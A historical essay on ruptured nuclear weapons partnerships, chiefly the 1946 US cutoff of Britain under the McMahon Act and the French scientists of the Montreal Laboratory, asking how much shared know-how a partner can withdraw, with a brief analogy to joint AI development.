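# Nuclear cooperation ruptures and whether shared know-how can be recalled

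## What a bomb program needs and what a partner can take back

Many of the states that have built nuclear weapons had help from another state, and several of those partnerships broke down before the weaker partner had a bomb. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing atomic information with Britain, its partner in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that produced the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union began helping China in the mid-1950s and had called its specialists home by August 1960. France helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and cut back its aid in 1960. French scientists who had worked during the war at the Montreal Laboratory, an Anglo-Canadian research centre tied to the Allied bomb effort, went home and applied what they had learned to France's own program. Britain, China, Israel and France all later acquired nuclear weapons.

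How much of a joint project can one side take back once the other side has worked on it? The question also applies to some current proposals for several states to develop advanced AI together, since any member might one day leave. The nuclear cases are older and historians know them far better, but a reader needs to know roughly what a bomb program consists of to understand them.

### What a first bomb takes

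An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The two materials used in practice are plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Both are called fissile material, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. To enrich uranium, a state needs a plant that can separate isotopes that are chemically almost identical. To get plutonium, it needs a reactor, where some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates the plutonium from the used fuel. It also needs a weapon design and people who can build a working weapon from it.

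In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis gives a longer list of what a bomb program needs: physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage very large construction projects. He says even this list is incomplete.

Fissile material is usually the slowest part of a bomb program to obtain. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), an American foreign-policy institute, judged that most states could draw an early bomb design and called fissile material the major technical barrier. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, told McClatchy News (2025) that specialists widely regard obtaining it as the hardest step. A few people can work on a design with paper and computers, but a state has to build, supply and learn to run large, specialised separation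 plants, reactors and reprocessing plants before they produce anything. Even the United States had only enough uranium 235 for one bomb in the summer of 1945, and according to Dennis it could not have made a second uranium bomb before January 1946.

There is also some evidence on the design side. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California ran the "Nth Country Experiment", which asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources, to learn whether a small country could do the same. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates.

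Turning a design into a bomb still takes a great deal of work, and the people who built the first one badly underestimated it, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan, that autumn, provided for a few dozen people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical problems that nobody had foreseen.

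Livermore is the closest thing to a test of how long design work takes alone. When it opened in September 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, its staff could read Los Alamos's papers and draw on the national stock of fissile material. Their first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and they had no success until March 1955. This was partly because they chose to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Still, two and a half years is a long time for a group that already had the material and the papers. Every other program had to produce its fissile material while designing its weapon, so, as MacKenzie concedes, nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The claim that fissile material is the slowest part therefore rests on specialists' judgment and the size of the plants.

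### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Know-how is the practical ability to make something work, and it exists in people, documents, tools and organisations. Some of it is explicit knowledge, such as drawings, reports and code, which people can write down and copy. The rest is tacit knowledge, a skill that is hard to put in writing and that people acquire through practice or by working beside someone who already has it.

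The plainest example of explicit knowledge is the stolen design that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence. It consisted of a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, which could be taken anywhere without losing any information. Dennis's example of tacit knowledge is how to build a cyclotron, an early machine for accelerating atomic particles. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which invented the cyclotron, published many papers on how it worked, yet only people who had already built one seemed able to build another somewhere else. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the country, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure he got one.

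The Soviet team had Fuchs's papers, the top priority of the state and a deliberate plan to copy, yet took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later said that the papers had not substantially reduced the number of experiments his people had to do. His testimony supports the importance of tacit knowledge, but he had reason to defend his colleagues' achievement, and much of the four years went into building an atomic industry from nothing. MacKenzie also allows that some of what newcomers lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering. Dennis is more cautious, and probably right, in arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it.

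The line between the two kinds of knowledge also shifts over time. Dennis describes how laboratories that first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each depended on one technician with "golden hands"; later they could buy a machine that did the job. Skills also decay when nobody practises them, and MacKenzie argues that a long enough pause in weapons work could lose knowledge that documents would not restore. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the same idea to disarmament. He treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies and institutions, which a state has to dismantle if it wants its disarmament to last. A partner that withdraws its help removes parts of another state's network, and what remains depends on which parts that state already holds for itself.

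### Five things a partner can try to withdraw

Future advice is the easiest to stop because the supplier can refuse to answer questions, with immediate effect, though this does not affect what it has already shared. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which ended the wartime exchange with Britain, forbade any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against its destructive use existed. The maximum penalty for passing on weapons data with intent to injure the United States was death.

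A supplier can recall only some of the people who carry the knowledge. It can order its own staff home, as Moscow did with its specialists in China, but it can't recall the recipient's staff, who build the bomb and whom it may have spent years training. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost always staffed their programs with their own nationals, sent a good part of the first generation abroad for training, and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. The Soviet Union had trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers by the time it recalled its advisers.

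A supplier can sometimes keep the documents. British scientists left their written records at Los Alamos under an agreement with the Americans. Back home, they wrote a working manual from memory that clearly described the bomb's parts and principle but was much weaker on how to make the parts. They had to produce the detailed experimental results again. Keeping the documents therefore deprives a partner of numbers and procedures that nobody memorises, but it achieves little if the partner has already made copies.

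A supplier can refuse to deliver more equipment and materials, but retrieving a reactor from another country's territory is harder. In 1946, the US Congress banned all exports of fissionable material. According to Shen and Xia in *Between aid and restriction*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his promise of a teaching model of an atomic bomb in June 1959, and China never received it. China did keep the research reactor, the cyclotron and the design data for a uranium separation plant that the Soviets had already handed over. A supplier may also be several parties with different interests. The Jewish Virtual Library records that the French company Saint-Gobain, which had a separate contract for Dimona's reprocessing plant, continued to honour it after President Charles de Gaulle ended the French government's involvement.

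Legal permission to use what the partners learned together is the least tangible of the five. The 1946 Act revoked every patent on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or for using it or atomic energy in weapons, and compensated the owners. It also gave legal force only to treaties approved by the Senate and agreements later approved by Congress, so a wartime understanding between an American president and a British prime minister could not override it. This withdrew the rights completely within the United States, but it does much less against a foreign government that has decided to build a bomb on its own soil, since American courts cannot stop British engineers from using what they know. Permission matters more when the former partner still wants something, such as trade, a renewed alliance or a licence to sell reactors abroad.

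### Cutoffs, departures and delay

A cutoff happens when a partner that supplies help stops supplying it. A departure happens when a partner, or its staff, leaves a joint project with what it has learned. Britain, China and Israel suffered cutoffs, while the French scientists of the Montreal Laboratory are a case of departure. In a cutoff, the supplier chooses the moment and still controls everything it has not handed over. In a departure, the staff take their knowledge with them, and the remaining partners can do little except hold them to their secrecy obligations. Britain's case had elements of both, since its scientists had also left Los Alamos with what they remembered, but it counts as a cutoff here because the rupture itself was an American decision to stop supplying information.

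People usually measure the effect of a cutoff on a bomb program in years of delay, meaning the difference between when the program succeeded and when it would have succeeded had the help continued. The second date can only be estimated, because the help did not continue.

It is tempting to use the time from the cutoff to the first test instead, which is easy to read off a calendar. Write C for the date of the cutoff, T for the actual date of success, and T* for the date of success with continued help. Then

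T − C = (T − T*) + (T* − C).

The time between a partner's withdrawal and a program's first test is the delay the withdrawal caused plus the time the program would have needed anyway. For a state that still has to build its plants, the second part can easily be the larger. If a program is five years from a test when its partner withdraws, and it tests after six, the withdrawal delayed it by one year.

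The interval has other faults. Britain tested in October 1952, a little over six years after the 1946 Act, but MacKenzie dates the start of its weapons program to 1947, so some months of that interval passed before there was a program to delay. For China, the interval is over five years if counted from the withdrawn model bomb and just over four if counted from the recall of the specialists. Losing help also does not always delay the bomb. If the design team loses its advisers while the fissile material is still years away, the designers may catch up before the material is ready. A cutoff can even speed up parts of a program by persuading a government to give it money and priority, in which case T* could in principle be later than T.

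Any figure for delay is therefore an estimate that depends on an argument about T*. Analysts regularly make such estimates, often before a program has succeeded or failed. After the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, McClatchy News reported that early U.S. intelligence assessments put the setback at a few months. Those assessments compared two projected timelines, one with the strikes and one without.

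Even T is uncertain for Israel, because Israel has never acknowledged a test. According to an account on Bunk, an American history site, Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the Six-Day War of June 1967. MacKenzie gives about 1968, with a question mark, and Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, say only that Israel reached the threshold of a weapons capability in the late 1960s. The table uses the 1967 date. All four of its rows end with a weapon, so they are a biased sample of broken partnerships that leaves out any program that died after losing its partner.

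| Program | Partner | Rupture | What the partners had shared | First weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | United States | Cutoff, August 1946 | Work inside Los Alamos, including the principle and components of the plutonium bomb | Test, October 1952 |
| France | Britain and Canada, in the Montreal Laboratory | Departure of the French scientists, complete by the end of 1946 | Research on reactors and on the chemistry of plutonium; no weapon design | Test, February 1960 |
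| China | Soviet Union | Cutoff, June 1959 to August 1960 | A research reactor, a cyclotron, design data for a uranium separation plant, training for thousands of engineers | Test, October 1964 |
| Israel | France | Partial cutoff, 1960 | The Dimona reactor and, through Saint-Gobain, a reprocessing plant | Devices assembled, 1967; no acknowledged test |

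## Britain after the McMahon Act of 1946

Britain lost American help in 1946 and tested a bomb six years later, using plutonium from plants it had built itself. How it did this depended largely on what its scientists had seen during the war. They had worked in the laboratory that designed the bomb but had never entered the plants that produced the plutonium, so they came home knowing a lot about bomb design and much less about plutonium production.

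### How Britain joined the American project

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, wrote a memorandum predicting that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Until then British officials had doubted that fission had much military use. A committee of scientists code-named MAUD took up the idea and sponsored research at four universities and at Imperial Chemical Industries. In July 1941 it reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and by September Prime Minister Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted its advice to go ahead. Brown points out in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire a bomb.

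The Americans had copies of the MAUD reports when they reviewed their own uranium research that year, and in October Franklin Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work. The British showed little enthusiasm, partly because they thought they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned him that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and said he did not want Britain at the mercy of a neighbour, however friendly.

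Britain lost its place because it hesitated. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, proposed a closer partnership in August 1942. By then, according to *The British Mission*, a short history by the British defence official Fakley, the US Army had taken over the American project under General Leslie Groves. The exchange of information soon shrank to little more than gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and the use of heavy water in reactors. Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled men for even a pilot enrichment plant. Its officials considered going on alone but concluded that a British bomb would come too late to affect the war.

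Churchill and Roosevelt restored the partnership with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. It barred each country from using the bomb against the other, and required both countries' consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to others. The consent clause had some effect. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) recounts that the British government, as well as the American one, formally authorized the bombings of Japan.

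The terms on sharing information were less equal. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, contains the text. The two governments promised "full and effective interchange" between people working on the same parts of the project in scientific research. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, they promised to share information only under arrangements that a joint body, the Combined Policy Committee, approved case by case, and only if these helped to finish the project sooner. Churchill also gave up any postwar industrial or commercial advantage beyond what the President considered fair. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to information about large plants, which it would need most because plants are usually the slowest part of a bomb program.

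The Quebec Agreement contained no clear promise to keep sharing information after the war. A year later, on 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and recorded that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. This commitment was much stronger, but it was only a note of a conversation, and according to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about it. According to Fandom's *Quebec Agreement*, a fan-written wiki page that cites the memoirs of the Manhattan Project officer Kenneth Nichols, someone misfiled the American copy, so the Secretary of War learned of the note only after the war, when the British supplied theirs. Groves doubted that the British copy was genuine until the American one turned up.

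### What British staff saw in America

After the Quebec Agreement, the British handed over many reports on their work, and Groves gave them a copy of his latest progress report to the President. He estimated the total cost of the American project at more than a billion dollars. Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists in America, concluded that Britain should give up the idea of a wartime project at home and send its people to help the Americans.

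About 35 of them joined Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which was working on an electromagnetic method of enriching uranium. They became full members of the group, and most stayed until the end of the war. Others worked on gaseous diffusion, but they had all left by the autumn of 1944.

The British team at Los Alamos eventually numbered 19, of whom six headed joint groups and a seventh headed a section. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Most of the later arrivals worked on assembling the bomb and on implosion, the method used to set off the plutonium bomb. The British physicist James Tuck contributed an important idea to the method. William Penney, who would later lead Britain's weapon team, arrived in 1944 to work on the explosive side.

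None of the 19 joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy. The American factories that produced it, at Hanford in Washington State, admitted no British scientists. British staff at the Montreal Laboratory learned some reactor physics and plutonium chemistry, but from research rather than from a working plant.

How much the British contributed in return is a matter of opinion. Groves often praised their work but added that the United States could have managed without them. Fakley thinks nobody can measure their contribution objectively, but he says there is no dispute that Britain gained considerably.

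### American refusals before the Act

The United States had largely stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain before the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, though historians usually date the cutoff to the Act. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later complained that when the war ended the Americans told the British they would get nothing more until the governments had made new arrangements.

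In Washington on 16 November 1945, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They left the details to the Combined Policy Committee, which tried to draft a new agreement. Meanwhile, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. American officials had to decide whether to help build plutonium plants in a country they thought would be badly exposed in a future war.

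The Americans decided against a new agreement. Their formal objection was that the United Nations Charter might require them to register it, which could upset the talks on international control of atomic energy. When the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead, the American members, with Canadian support, replied that this would not solve the problem. The committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946.

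Attlee appealed to Truman the next day. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper instalment of Truman's memoirs, prints parts of the correspondence. Attlee argued that the engineering knowledge had accumulated in America only because the two countries had divided the work that way, and that Britain had agreed because it expected to share the results. Truman answered on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war, and that he would not have signed the November memorandum if anyone had told him it created such a duty. He added that he did not want people to say that the three governments had called for international control one day and arranged to build another atomic plant the next.

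Truman had the stronger argument about the Quebec Agreement, since its clause on plants existed only to finish the wartime project. But in the passages he printed, he did not address the Hyde Park understanding, which covered military as well as commercial purposes and would end only if both sides agreed. Attlee had the stronger case on that understanding, though it depended on a document that Roosevelt had kept from his own officials.

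*What's the Context?* (2022), an entry on the UK government's history blog, explains that the Americans also refused because they did not think it in their interest to help Britain. They knew, the post explains, that the scientists returning from the Manhattan Project made Britain the country most likely to build the next bomb. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto 2015), a doctoral thesis based on British archives, goes further, arguing that the Americans seem to have used their atomic advantage against Britain to strengthen their own postwar position.

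Truman's letter shows that his administration had refused to share plant information more than three months before the Act became law. Attlee nevertheless told the House of Commons in 1954 that he believed the administration had been fully prepared to keep its word until Congress prevented it. The Act still mattered because, from August 1946, Truman could no longer reverse the refusal without Congress.

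### What the Act forbade and what its sponsors knew

The Act became known by the name of its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut. Its main purpose was to transfer control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission, and most of the debate was about this change. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against a rival bill, May-Johnson, because it gave the military too much say. The Senate approved McMahon's bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

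The original bill offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. Then in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and a British court later jailed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory. The news helped those in Washington who wanted to keep atomic information secret. The title of the bill's section on information soon changed from "Dissemination" to "Control". The final text created the category of "restricted data", which covered civilian as well as military information, and made no exception for wartime allies. The ban therefore covered most of what Britain wanted to know about reactors and plutonium separation, as well as weapon design.

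McMahon later said he had not known what Roosevelt had promised. Churchill, by then prime minister again, showed him the Quebec Agreement at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952, a date he gave in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1954). In a Commons debate nine days before that answer, also recorded in Hansard, Churchill said McMahon had told him, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act."

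The remark comes only from Churchill, who repeated it after McMahon's death while attacking Attlee. But Churchill also read out a public statement in which McMahon said that nobody had disclosed the nature of the wartime agreements to him or his committee when they framed the law. Churchill thought McMahon had made the statement when Britain's test succeeded. McMahon must have made it earlier, because he spoke of the test as still to come and died in July 1952, before it happened. The error does not affect the substance of the statement, and there is little reason to doubt that the committee was uninformed.

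It is less clear that the committee would have written a different law had it known the wartime terms. The document Churchill showed McMahon did not commit the United States to share plant information after the war. Congress could also respond to the wartime terms in 1947, when the administration had to tell the new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Britain could veto the use of the bomb and was receiving half the uranium from the Congo. In response, the United States negotiated to end the veto and obtain more uranium, and Congress did not loosen the Act until 1954.

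Few people in London knew the terms of the Quebec Agreement either. Herbert Morrison, who had sat in the War Cabinet, told the Commons in the 1954 debate that ministers entitled to know about it had known. According to Hansard, he withdrew the claim three days later after checking. The following week, in another answer in Hansard, Churchill explained that the agreement was too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratifying it never arose in either country.

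The last member of the British team, Ernest Titterton, left Los Alamos on 12 April 1947, eight months after Truman signed the Act. By then, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, British scientists there could no longer read even the reports they had written.

### Building the plants and the bomb

British officials began contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945. In May 1946 Lord Portal, who ran the production program, told the Commonwealth prime ministers that work was under way on a research establishment at Harwell, near Oxford, and that research would start there early the next year, according to the *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, published by Australia's foreign ministry. Britain had therefore committed itself to a research centre and large reactors before the McMahon Act passed and before formally deciding to make a weapon.

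A special committee of ministers, which met only once, decided on 8 January 1947 to build a British bomb. The ministers responsible for the economy were not there, and Attlee's government knew that it could hardly afford the project. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. A retired official later remembered him saying that Britain must have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", though the minutes record his views in milder language. The ministers could take this decision partly because men who had helped design the American bomb were returning to Britain.

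Around the start of February, the British diplomat Roger Makins offered to give the Americans a list of 12 to 14 specific obstacles that the British and Canadians had run into, most of them at Chalk River, the Canadian reactor site. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State* records that these would not stop the work but might hold up particular operations for six months or more, and that Makins wanted to know how the Americans had got past them. Makins admitted that most were matters of know-how rather than basic science. When Acheson asked about the construction, dropping and detonation of the bomb, Makins said he thought the British already knew as much as the Americans.

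Makins was negotiating, so he had reason to make the request look small and Britain look strong. But his claim that Britain needed help with plants and little help with a weapon fits what British staff had and had not seen during the war.

Britain chose plutonium for its first bomb, even though it had seen more of the American work on uranium, because planners expected reactors to give them more bombs for the money than an enrichment plant. Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of production, was less upset about the Act than many of his colleagues because he thought it would make the British think for themselves. His team built two air-cooled reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, whereas the Americans had cooled theirs at Hanford with water. The designs were British and drew on research at Harwell and experience from Canada. The first reactor started up in October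 1950 and the second in June 1951.

Hinton's team built a reprocessing plant beside the Windscale reactors, and it began work in early 1952. British chemists had developed its process in Canada, and it differed from the one used at Hanford during the war, so this step required more new invention than any other. British metallurgists also had to learn for themselves how to turn plutonium into metal parts, because nobody on the British team had worked on that at Los Alamos. The papers that helped with the plants were mostly Britain's own, from its wartime research and the Montreal Laboratory.

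The weapon depended much more on memory. Penney ran the project under the cover name High Explosive Research, and he and several others had worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. They started from the manual the returning scientists had written from memory, and they had to repeat experiments whose results were in American files. Makins was therefore right if he meant that Britain understood how the bomb worked, but too optimistic if he meant that it could start building one immediately.

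On 3 October 1952 the team exploded its bomb inside the hull of a frigate, HMS Plym, off the Monte Bello Islands in Western Australia. The design derived from the one team members had helped develop in 1944 and 1945, and the plutonium came from an industry Britain had built largely without American engineering help.

### The exchange of 1948 and the exposure of Fuchs

The two governments had partly reopened the exchange before then, because the Americans wanted Britain's uranium ore. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain's plants were not ready to use it, so British stocks grew while the American program ran short.

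Relations had improved little by June 1947, when Bevin told the American ambassador that people in Britain felt the United States had not honoured the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). The Americans replied by pointing to the McMahon Act.

In November 1947 the Truman administration decided to negotiate. Arneson lists its aims as tidying up the wartime agreements, obtaining the British stockpile and a good share of future ore from the Congo, limiting how much ore Britain could store, and winning British support in talks with South Africa. Sharing information was not among them. The talks produced an understanding on 7 January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, which replaced the Quebec Agreement and so ended Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. In return the Americans agreed to exchange information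 in nine areas, as far as the Act allowed.

The arrangement favored the Americans, who consistently received most of the available ore, while British stocks fell to what current operations needed. Arneson admits that the United States was "more restrictive" with information than Britain would have liked. Once Britain disclosed that it was building a weapon, American officials argued over how much technical help to give, especially with plutonium production. Donald Maclean, the British official who delivered this news, was a Soviet agent. The nine areas were a minor help at best, and Britain developed its reactors and reprocessing plant itself.

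After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Whatever chance there was ended in February 1950, when the British exposed Klaus Fuchs as a spy. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and did not come out in his time. After Los Alamos, Fuchs had become head of theoretical physics at Harwell. He also advised Penney's team, helping to carry into the British bomb project the wartime knowledge he had already given to Moscow. His contribution is hard to separate from that of colleagues who came home with much the same knowledge.

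Klaus Fuchs's arrest for espionage in 1950 did mainly diplomatic damage. Penney lost an able theorist, but by then many other people knew what Fuchs knew, and a growing body of British experimental results covered it too. Britain tested its first atomic bomb less than three years later. The case gave the Americans a real reason to doubt that Britain could keep secrets, and Maclean's defection to the Soviet Union in 1951 increased that doubt.

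### How cooperation resumed in 1958

Churchill hoped that a British bomb would persuade the Americans to share again, but it did not do so at once. The United States already had a large stockpile of fission bombs, and in November 1952, a month after the British test, it exploded its first thermonuclear device. One congressman compared exchanging atomic information with Britain to trading a horse for a rabbit.

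Military contacts remained closer than political ones. *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain* (Ball, 1995) shows that the two air forces stayed close throughout the period of the Act, and that between 1955 and 1958 two projects equipped the Royal Air Force with American atomic and thermonuclear weapons. Congress had amended the Act in 1954, and in June 1955 the two governments signed an agreement on atomic information for mutual defence. Ball concludes that the British force was already becoming subordinate to the American one by then, well before Britain agreed to buy American missiles.

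Full cooperation came only after American priorities changed. In July 1954 Churchill's government decided to build a thermonuclear bomb, and Britain began testing in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, the new prime minister, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower, a wartime colleague, suggesting that they pool their efforts. Congress amended the law again, and on 3 July 1958 the two countries signed the defence agreement that still governs their nuclear cooperation.

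According to Fakley, an official of the British defence ministry, the two sides compared notes and found that their weapons technology had developed in "remarkably similar" ways over the previous 11 years. He had some interest in saying so, and the similarity must have been limited to principles, since the American program was far larger. Still, it suggests that the Act had not kept Britain from learning how such weapons worked.

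The new agreement helped Britain most with things it had not yet built. In WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a television interview, a British participant recalled that Britain no longer needed American data on enriching uranium when the exchange resumed, because it had built its own diffusion plant at Capenhurst. Britain did receive the design of a nuclear submarine reactor, which it valued.

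## French scientists of the Montreal Laboratory and France's nuclear program

The French scientists who worked in the Anglo-Canadian project during the war knew about reactors and plutonium chemistry, which the British team at Los Alamos had learned little about, but none of them had worked on a bomb. The Americans could not end cooperation with France in 1946, because the French state had never belonged to the partnership. Instead, they tried to stop a few individuals from taking their knowledge home. They mostly failed, but France did not test a bomb until 1960.

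### How five French scientists joined the project

In 1939 Frédéric Joliot's laboratory at the Collège de France in Paris was one of the leading groups studying fission. Its members included the Austrian physicist Hans Halban and the Russian-born physicist Lew Kowarski. In May 1939 Joliot, Halban, Kowarski and the theorist Francis Perrin filed three patents on their fission work, and all but Perrin filed two more in the spring of 1940. Delime (2022), in *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, argues that the team could have competed to build the world's first reactor if the German invasion had not broken it up.

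A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. The French chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and in early 1940 they obtained the world's entire stock from Norway, 186 kilograms in 26 cans. When France collapsed that June, Halban and Kowarski took the cans to England and continued their work at Cambridge, while Joliot stayed in France.

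Three more scientists joined through the Free French, Charles de Gaulle's movement in exile. Jules Guéron, a chemist, went to Britain in 1940 to enlist, and joined the Cambridge group in early 1942. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist at the Radium Institute in Paris, had lost his post under the Vichy government's anti-Jewish laws. Pierre Auger was a physicist who worked mainly on cosmic rays. At the end of 1942 the British moved most of the group to Montreal, to be closer to American reactor research and to supplies of uranium and heavy water. Halban directed the new laboratory, while Kowarski, who had fallen out with him, stayed in Cambridge.

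In September 1942 Halban and Kowarski signed contracts with the British government's research department, under which Britain and France would exchange patent rights. Sir John Anderson understood the contracts to mean that Britain would eventually share the contents of later patents with France. But less than a year later, in the Quebec Agreement, Britain promised not to share atomic information with any third country without American consent.

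American officials distrusted the group. They suspected that the British wanted atomic power for commercial profit, and the patents strengthened that suspicion. The Frenchmen had kept their nationality and their ties to de Gaulle, with whom Washington was on bad terms. Groves also believed that Joliot had collaborated with the Germans, although Joliot had been active in the Resistance. Joliot's membership of the Communist Party added to the distrust. Halban's technical reputation did little to reduce it, because Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor in Chicago, doubted his measurements.

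The Americans also thought they could do without the French. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the American project, wrote in December 1942 that Halban had perhaps thought more about heavy-water reactors than anyone in either country. But Conant concluded that losing the whole group would not greatly hamper the American effort, and recommended restricting the exchange of information.

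### What they learned in Chicago and Canada

Goldschmidt learned about plutonium before the restrictions took hold. In the summer of 1942 he spent three months in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, whose laboratory was working out the chemistry of the new element. When he returned to Chicago in February 1943, he quietly took away four micrograms of plutonium. According to Delime, almost everything the Montreal chemists knew about plutonium by 1944 came from Goldschmidt's stay in Chicago and experiments on this sample.

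Groves then refused to share any information on plutonium chemistry with Montreal. John Cockcroft, the British physicist who replaced Halban as director in April 1944, would not stay under those conditions. Chadwick negotiated a compromise in which Groves kept the ban on information but agreed to send a few irradiated uranium rods from the American reactor at Oak Ridge. Before accepting, Cockcroft asked Goldschmidt whether the rods would be enough, and Goldschmidt told him the team could manage without new American data.

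Goldschmidt's team separated six milligrams of plutonium from the rods. It then tested about 200 commercial solvents to find one that would separate uranium and plutonium from the waste products of fission, and by May 1945 it had narrowed the list to about half a dozen. Goldschmidt finished the study alone and worked out a process for a pilot plant at Chalk River.

Delime shows that Friedrich Paneth headed the Canadian chemistry division until 1944, when a Canadian, Edgar Steacie, replaced him. A popular history, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, has Goldschmidt heading the division in 1942. It also credits him with helping to develop PUREX, the reprocessing method that became standard worldwide, during his time in Chicago. Goldschmidt's own process used a different solvent from PUREX, and he admitted that it did not suit industrial production.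 Guéron later called it a false discovery because it worked only thanks to a side reaction peculiar to the rods they were treating. The Canadians dropped it once the Americans published theirs. Delime still counts it as a success, since the team had found a workable method under an embargo. Goldschmidt therefore took home experience of searching for a process and handling plutonium, more than a process France could copy.

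Kowarski came to Montreal only in the summer of 1944, after Cockcroft had taken over. The laboratory was designing a large heavy-water reactor called NRX, and its theorists were unsure how best to arrange the fuel. Cockcroft asked Kowarski to build a small reactor first, which would produce almost no power and so need no cooling. Kowarski named it ZEEP, for Zero Energy Experimental Pile. He visited two reactors near Chicago, spent two days with Walter Zinn, who had built the first heavy-water reactor, and adopted some of Zinn's ideas. The United States also supplied most of the heavy water.

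ZEEP first sustained a chain reaction on 5 September 1945, eleven months after Kowarski formally proposed it. It was the first working reactor outside the United States. Kowarski was a little disappointed that his colleagues now saw him as an engineer rather than a physicist, but France would need the practical experience he had gained.

Guéron worked on chemistry and, under Cockcroft, held a central post in the laboratory. Auger headed the physics division until he left in the spring of 1944, before the major work on the two reactors began. Halban knew the most about the project as a whole. In January 1945 American officials listed what the four Frenchmen still in Canada might know. The list covered the Canadian sites, the heavy-water reactor, research on another fissile isotope of uranium, and some details of the Chicago and Hanford reactors, but not the design of the bomb.

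### American attempts to contain them

By then three of the Frenchmen had broken their secrecy oaths. In July 1944 de Gaulle visited Ottawa, where Guéron got three minutes alone with him. Guéron told him that the Americans would have a uranium weapon of extraordinary power within a year and would use it against Japan, and that France should resume research as soon as it could. Auger, who had since left for London, and Goldschmidt had agreed on the message beforehand. Goldschmidt later wrote that the Americans had helped push them into telling de Gaulle by treating them as potential traitors.

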